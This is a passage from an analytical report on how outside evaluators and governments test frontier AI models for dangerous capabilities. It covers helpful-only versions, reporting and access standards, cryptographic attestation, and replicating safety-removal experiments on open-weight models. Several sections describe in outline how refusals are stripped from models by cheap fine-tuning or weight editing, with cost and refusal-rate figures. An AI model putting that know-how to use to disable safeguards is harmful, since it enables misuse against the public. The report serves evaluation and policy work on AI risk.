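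METR's statement about Mythos 5.1 also shows how much an outside assessment can depend on the company. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It added a few tests of its own, which it calls complementary. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 was probably more capable than current public models, but that its skills alone were probably not enough to fully automate AI research. Anthropic accurately calls these findings consistent with its own assessment, but METR says its work was not meant to verify that the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

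Governments get broader access but publish less about it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI will test the models in classified environments. According to the part of CAISI's announcement that OrangeSlices AI reprinted, the center had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and developers "frequently" gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. Those safeguards could be classifiers, refusal training or both, and CAISI does not say which developers provided such models or how often.

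The UK institute already receives pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to evidence given to Parliament in July 2026 and described in eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. That evidence covers when the institute gets the models but not whether they still have their safeguards. In an early statement of its approach, the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it kept its methods confidential to prevent people from using them to manipulate the tests, and that it planned to publish only some of its results. It is sensible to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train for them. But the institute could say which version of a model it had received without revealing any questions.

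### What evaluators and the public take on trust

In all these cases the developer made and supplied the version. An evaluator may notice that a version is suspiciously weak or still refuses, but one that is slightly worse than the released model would look normal.

Confidentiality limits what evaluators can tell the public. METR understood informally that OpenAI would review its GPT-5.6 Sol post only for confidential information, and says it made no changes it considered problematic. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR still considers such work an excellent step forward, and finds it reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets. Checking for trade secrets doesn't require a right to suppress conclusions, so future agreements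 could limit a company's review to specific technical details.

The public also has to trust the evaluator. METR became more confident about the upper limit of Mythos 5.1's ability by using a source it could not disclose, and readers cannot judge how good that source was. METR also depends on companies for access. It says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens, the units in which companies measure model use. Any evaluator that needs a company's permission for its next test has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. This does not show that METR softens its findings, and its public complaint about OpenAI's thresholds suggests that it does not.

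A government agency depends less on a company's goodwill. According to Fortune (2026), the US government effectively took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with Anthropic to improve security before making them available. The government decided not to publish the framework it uses to evaluate models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules". The public may have less reason to worry about commercial pressure on a government evaluator, but it can't see what a model had to do to pass.

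Giving more evaluators a helpful-only version also creates a security problem. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* reports RUSI's finding that evaluators may keep their access indefinitely, because developers have no standard procedures for monitoring or revoking it. A forgotten account is much more serious when it gives access to a model that doesn't refuse requests. Developers can reduce this risk with temporary accounts that expire automatically, which Charnock and colleagues say companies in other industries already use.

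### Reporting standards

The easiest remedy is to require developers to report exactly what they tested, following a standard such as STREAM, which Reed and colleagues applied to three developers' reports in 2025. If Anthropic had named the version behind each biology score for Mythos 5.1, readers would not have to guess which scores came from the helpful-only snapshot.

A reporting standard would give auditors specific statements to check, though it can't show that those statements are true. It would also help if outside evaluators followed the same standard, since METR does not say in its summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol test whether the figures came from the railfree version or the ordinary one.

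Other standards cover access. One called AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluator is studying, and the European code requires "appropriate" access, but neither describes concretely when an evaluator needs which kind. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make this clearer:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
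| AL1 | Questions and answers only | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full access, including fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

These levels would clearly improve on "appropriate", but they don't specify which version of the model an evaluator gets. A developer could provide a helpful-only model at AL1 with almost no information about how it was made. An evaluator could also have AL2 access to a model that still refuses harmful requests. A standard for dangerous-capability tests should therefore specify the version separately from the level.

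### Proving which weights someone tested

Cryptography could give evaluators firmer evidence about what they are testing. Before the tests begin, a developer can give an auditor a hash of the model's weights, a short string that serves as a fingerprint because changing even one weight produces a different string. The developer then runs the model in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement of which weights and which test it ran. The auditor checks that the hash in the signed statement matches the one it already has. A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically, without special hardware, that certain answers came from the weights with that hash, while keeping the weights secret.

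Either method could prove that two evaluators tested the same version, or that a developer didn't switch models during testing. Either could also confirm Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights.

Proof that a helpful-only version scored 50 on a weapons test wouldn't show whether the developer made it from the released model or from a much weaker snapshot. Hashes can't show this either, because the training that removed the refusals changed the weights and therefore the hash. To show it, the developer would also have to prove how it trained the helpful-only version, which would take far more computation than proving a test result. Running harmless tests on both models in the enclave and comparing the scores would take less computation. This would expose a large difference in ability, though not necessarily a small one.

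Attestation also can't show whether the testers used good prompts, or whether the developer ran other tests and didn't disclose the results. The technology isn't ready for routine use either. Charnock and colleagues say these tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate. Secure enclaves, for example, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

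### The auditors that six companies agreed to hire

An auditor inside the company could check much of what evaluators now take on trust. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to hire such an auditor by December 31, 2026, under a September accord with the White House. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the commitment to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by the same date.

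The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no deadline applies to the auditors' work itself. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the government announced no way to enforce the accord and describes its requirements for outside assessment as broad. The auditors may also spend their time on dangers other than a person using a model to make a weapon. The accord's internal controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and stop them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and an auditor could report thoroughly on those dangers without asking about a helpful-only version.

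To check these claims, an auditor would need the company's records as well as its models. The records would have to include training logs that show which snapshot the helpful-only version came from and a complete, dated list of test runs. This requires no new technology, but the company would have to let the auditor search its systems directly instead of choosing which files to provide.

The contracts will also determine how much the public learns. If a company can choose its auditor, limit the questions and approve the report, readers will be in much the same position as with METR's reviews. They would be better off if the auditor could publish its conclusions without permission and state which records it requested but did not receive. The terms the White House announced in December do not commit the companies to either.

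## What can outsiders test when the weights are released?

An auditor who wants to test a closed model without its refusals has to ask the developer for that version. If the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can make such a version, test it and publish the results without the developer's permission. But their version may differ from the one the developer tested, so releasing the weights makes some of the developer's claims much easier to check than others.

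### How to repeat the test

An outsider would go through five steps:

1. Download the weights, run the ordinary model, and see whether it matches the developer's scores on a few harmless public tests. If it doesn't, the setup is probably wrong.
2. Remove the refusals, either with a little extra training or by editing the weights directly.
3. Count how often the modified model still refuses.
4. Give both versions the same harmless tasks, to find out whether the change damaged the model's general ability.
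5. Run the dangerous-capability tests on the modified model and compare its scores with the developer's.

Researchers have known for several years that removing refusals is easy. Bowen and colleagues cite early work on Meta's Llama 2 chat models. Gade and colleagues cheaply removed the safety training from the 13-billion-parameter model, and Lermen and Rogers-Smith did the same with the 70-billion-parameter one. According to the title of a 2024 paper by Volkov, removing Llama 3's safety training took "minutes". It is harder to determine how capable the model is afterwards.

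### Llama 3 without its refusals

In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Bowen and colleagues report trying this on five Llama 3 models. They trained each one on 55 harmful requests with detailed answers, then compared it with the original. HellaSwag is a harmless test in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, and AdvBench is a collection of harmful requests. The last two columns use the same 39 dangerous chemistry requests as their study of closed models. Figures are percentages before and after this training.

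| Model | HellaSwag score | Multiple-choice chemistry score | AdvBench refusals | Chemistry requests refused | Chemistry requests answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 60 → 58 | 22 → 23 | 98 → 1 | 74 → 8 | 15 → 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73 → 72 | 28 → 29 | 99 → 2 | 84 → 3 | 18 → 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80 → 80 | 54 → 52 | 99 → 0 | 80 → 8 | 18 → 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86 → 86 | 64 → 64 | 85 → 6 | 46 → 8 | 15 → 15 |
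| Llama 3.3 70B | 86 → 86 | 66 → 66 | 69 → 5 | 64 → 21 | 15 → 23 |

Refusals fell steeply, while scores on the harmless tests barely changed. For the three larger models, this is good evidence that refusal training had left their knowledge of chemistry intact. The two smallest models had little knowledge to preserve, since they scored near the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The last column is harder to explain. If the original models had been refusing dangerous requests they could answer correctly, the modified models should have answered more of them correctly, but only one of the five did. Bowen and colleagues have little confidence in these figures, partly because the automated grading is inconsistent. It recorded the original 3B model as refusing 84% of the requests and answering 18% correctly, which adds up to more than 100%. The one improvement, from 15% to 23%, is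 also only about three answers. Even so, this is the only column that measures whether a model gave correct help with a dangerous request, and it shows no clear gain.

Dombrowski and colleagues ran a larger experiment with the Safety Gap Toolkit, which they published so that others could repeat the procedure. They used a language model to write 1,111 harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Most of the original Llama 3 models complied with fewer than 5% of the biological questions, while the versions with refusals removed complied with up to 95%. Scores on harmless multiple-choice biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, and removing the refusals hardly changed them.

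To estimate how much useful help an attacker would get, Dombrowski and colleagues multiply a model's accuracy on harmless questions by the rate at which it complies with harmful requests. A model with 85% accuracy and 5% compliance scores 0.04. If its compliance rises to 95% and its accuracy stays the same, it scores 0.81.

They would have preferred to use realistic dangerous requests with expert-checked answers, but they know of no such test and warn that publishing one could be a security risk. Their shortcut assumes that a model is as good at dangerous questions as at harmless ones. In the table, the modified Llama 3.1 70B complied with 92% of the chemistry requests and got 64% of the multiple-choice questions right, so the shortcut would give 0.59. The grader found only 15% of its answers to the dangerous requests correct. Part of this gap is to be expected, because producing an answer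 is harder than choosing one of four, but the shortcut could still greatly overstate the help an attacker would get.

### Does the modified model still work?

In 2025, researchers at FAR.AI fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to remove its refusals. The model had learned from the answers of DeepSeek R1, which is almost ten times as large. The researchers also fine-tuned closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through commercial fine-tuning services. Before this training, the models refused nearly every harmful request, and none scored above 6% on an automated measure of how specific and convincing their harmful answers were, but afterwards they all scored above 80%.

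One attempt on the R1 relative damaged the model but got the grader's highest score, 93%, with only 1.7% of requests refused. When the researchers read its answers, they found that the model had stopped reasoning and that the answers had become much worse. Testers who looked only at refusals and harmfulness scores would have wrongly picked this version.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured a similar loss with harmless trivia questions. Models whose refusals they removed by extra training typically gave answers 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals, with smaller losses in larger models. Editing the weights directly caused almost no loss. Multiple-choice scores did not reveal the damage, which is a good reason to include written answers in the fourth step. Because the loss depended on how the refusals were removed, an outsider who gets a low dangerous-capability score should try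 another removal method before concluding that the developer was right.

### What government institutes have tested

Government institutes have tested much newer open-weight models, but generally with their refusal training in place. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US center CAISI downloaded the Chinese company's model weights and ran them on its own servers. It first reproduced Z.ai's scores on two public tests, in science and mathematics. Z.ai had also said that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test whose questions CAISI had kept private. Z.ai was describing results on standard tests, whose questions can end up in a model's training data.

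CAISI didn't test a version of GLM-5.2 without refusal training, but this matters little for its cybersecurity results because the model never refused during ten exploit-writing tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity when it came out. Outsiders had therefore measured a dangerous ability for which Z.ai had published no scores.

CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 complied more often than the US models CAISI tested. Readers can't tell from this how much a version without refusals would help someone make a weapon.

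The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the two models four to seven months behind the best closed models. V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, and AISI got past this by trying again. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

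The two institutes also jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights became public. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that Yong and colleagues removed the refusal safeguards from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in April 2026 with $500 of fine-tuning, and that the model seemed to keep nearly all its abilities.

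### Has anyone repeated OpenAI's gpt-oss tests?

OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss would be the most interesting test to repeat, because it has no published equivalent. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that they know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported such tests before release.

Outsiders have the ordinary gpt-oss weights but not the fine-tuned ones, which Wallace and colleagues did not release. They also described the training only in outline, to avoid instructing attackers. Some of their biology data is public, including multiple-choice questions from WMDP, which Bowen and Dombrowski also used. The rest includes OpenAI's internal datasets, one of which it made with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Outsiders who train a model on the public data, including the WMDP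 questions, cannot then use those questions to test it fairly.

Outsiders could repeat some of the tests more easily than others. OpenAI says in its model card that it has never published the questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, and that SecureBio's virology questions are "fully held-out". OpenAI's test on unpublished protocols is based on procedures that aren't available online. But the test on published protocols uses 108 questions adapted from a public dataset, and the capture-the-flag challenges are also public, so an outsider could build close versions of both.

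There seems to be no well-known case of an outsider repeating the whole exercise. SecureBio tested a fine-tuned gpt-oss, but OpenAI supplied it. Meta ran biology tests on gpt-oss as a comparison for its own open-weight coding model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) records that gpt-oss refused 3–4% of the questions on two of those tests, so Meta evidently tested it without removing its refusals.

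There is also no clear case of outsiders finding more dangerous ability in a modified model than its developer had reported. This is not very reassuring, because only OpenAI had published figures that such a finding could contradict. The nearest evidence is about general ability. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a small amount of fine-tuning, combined with longer reasoning, raised a model's performance significantly above what its developer had advertised.

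### Three claims that need different evidence

When a developer says it has tested the worst case for an open-weight model, it is making at least three claims.

| Claim | Can outsiders test it with the released weights? | What else they would need |
|---|---|---|
| The model stays below a dangerous level even after fine-tuning | Yes, and one success would refute it | A precise public definition of the dangerous level |
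| The developer's figures for its modified version are accurate | Not directly | The modified weights and the test questions |
| The developer ran the tests before release | No | Dated records, or witnesses |

The first claim is about the model itself, so anyone can look for a counterexample. If one team fine-tunes gpt-oss and shows that it gives novices substantial help with a known biological weapon, OpenAI's conclusion was wrong, even if many other teams failed. OpenAI defines High in biology as giving novices this kind of help. It also publishes indicative score thresholds for some tests, but it considers more than scores when it rates a model. A team whose version beat the expert benchmark on every biology test would have a strong argument, but OpenAI could still reply that High requires more. Developers could avoid such disputes by stating the claim precisely, for example that nobody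 with a million dollars and the methods of 2025 could get the model above 36% on a particular test.

Outsiders can use the same method to test a claim that a safeguard is durable. Some developers justify releasing weights by saying that they filtered hazardous material out of the training data. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) examined this safeguard in protein models, which are much smaller than leading language models. Filtering weakened the abilities it targeted and left others largely intact, but fine-tuning could sometimes restore the targeted abilities.

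The second claim is about a particular set of modified weights. OpenAI reported that its fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 25.7% on unpublished protocols. If an outsider's fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 20% on the same questions, the outsider might have trained it less well. If it scored 35%, OpenAI would have underestimated what an attacker could do, but 25.7% could still be the correct score for OpenAI's version.

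Outsiders can more easily check the published scores of the ordinary model. OpenAI says the larger gpt-oss model scored 80.1% without tools on GPQA Diamond, a public science test that anyone can run on the released weights. A close match would be some evidence that OpenAI tests carefully, but it would not confirm the company's biology scores. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final snapshot instead of the released version, so even their scores for the unmodified model may not match an outsider's exactly.

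Repeated tests often give slightly different results. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the available flags on ExploitBench, while its joint report with the UK institute gives the model 24% on the same benchmark. So a gap of two or three points between a developer's score and an outsider's is weak evidence that either made a mistake.

The third claim is about the order of events, which the weights don't record. OpenAI published its test results in the model card dated August 5, 2025, and METR had reviewed an early draft of the research paper. This makes it much more believable that OpenAI did the work before release, but the evidence comes from documents and reviewers, not from the weights. If another developer released identical weights without testing them, outsiders could not tell the difference by experimenting on the model.

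### Cost, secret questions and skill

Yong and colleagues removed a model's refusals for $500, which a small research group can afford. Trying to make a model as dangerous as possible can be very expensive, and OpenAI imagined an attacker who would spend at least a million dollars on computing. Few nonprofits could spend that much to check one claim about one model, so most outside replications are likely to test a helpful-only version, which won't show what extra training on dangerous tasks could add.

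The newest models are also difficult to run. According to Forkast, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a download of about 1.56 terabytes. Holding those weights in memory would take about twenty 80-gigabyte processors, whereas the larger gpt-oss model fits on one. Training would take considerably more. Dombrowski and colleagues had eight such processors, but their toolkit could not remove the refusals from the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, so they had to write separate software and work with a compressed copy.

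Running the tests can be cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Comparing a model with human experts costs much more. OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience take a test on published protocols to set the expert benchmark.

Keeping test questions secret keeps them out of training data and keeps hazardous material from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. An independent organisation could resolve much of this conflict by holding the questions and running them on both the developer's modified model and any version that outsiders submit. SecureBio already holds questions of this kind. The developer would still have to give the organisation its modified weights or access to them.

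The tester's skill and tools also affect the comparison. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also says that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, software and the amount of text it lets a model produce. A poor setup usually makes a model look weaker than it is, so an outsider's score may be lower than the developer's only because the developer knows its own model better.

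### Attackers get the same freedom

Once the weights are released, anyone can do what the researchers do. Casper and colleagues report that people download the larger gpt-oss more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone, and that the site hosts thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. An attacker may therefore not need to modify a model themselves. CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot study of terrorist misuse that found an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on open-weight models modified in this way.

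The timing makes this worse, because outsiders can test the weights only after release. If they show a month later that fine-tuning makes the model dangerous, the developer has already used the refuted claim to justify the release and can no longer withdraw the model.

Developers can reply that letting people check their claims isn't the only reason to release weights. Open-weight models let hospitals and companies keep their data private and let academics study how models work. Once the weights are public, attackers can modify them whether or not researchers do, so outside testing adds little risk and can warn defenders about what to expect. This is a good reason to test open models, but not to publish a dangerous one just to prove that the developer tested it honestly. A developer that only wants people to believe its results can give evaluators private access, which is much safer and can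 be withdrawn.

A staged release would let outsiders do some of the testing before the weights are published. Casper and colleagues describe ways for developers to widen access gradually, including first offering fine-tuning through an API. Selected outsiders could then try to make the model dangerous while the developer could still cancel the release.

Kimi K3 had a brief stage of this kind. Moonshot made the model available on July 16, 2026, and released the weights on July 27. The British and American institutes published their assessment, which covered the model's hacking ability, on July 23, before the release became irreversible. But the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, and the assessment includes no fine-tuned version. Eleven days is also very little time to collect dangerous training data, fine-tune a model of that size and test the result. A developer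 that wanted a serious check would have to allow more time and be willing to change its plans.

### What open models can show about closed ones

Experiments on open models help researchers learn how refusals work in general. The Llama results suggest that ordinary refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. Developers of closed models use related methods, so their models probably also keep abilities that customers don't see, which is a reason to test helpful-only versions.

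Researchers can also compare open models before and after their refusals are removed to see how much quality they lose. Anthropic did not make this comparison directly for Mythos 5. Some Llama models became noticeably worse, but the same may not be true of Anthropic's helpful-only version. The company may have used a gentler method, and Dombrowski and colleagues found that larger models lost less quality.

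It is much riskier to use an open model's score to estimate what a closed model can do, such as using a version of GLM-5.2 without refusals to estimate the abilities of a helpful-only Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks, but it was closer to the older Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated networks. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking. Two models that are equally good at finding software flaws could differ greatly in biology.

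A suitable open model also tends to arrive months too late to inform the closed model's release. CAISI found in 2025 that the best US model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every test, and judged November's Kimi K2 Thinking to be only a modest improvement on V3.1. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had since narrowed but was still months long.

If a developer had said that its closed model could not help with a dangerous task, and an open model of similar general ability later did the task easily, outsiders would have good reason to ask how hard the developer had tried to get its own model to help. They would need the developer's records to find out, because the open model might simply be better at that task.
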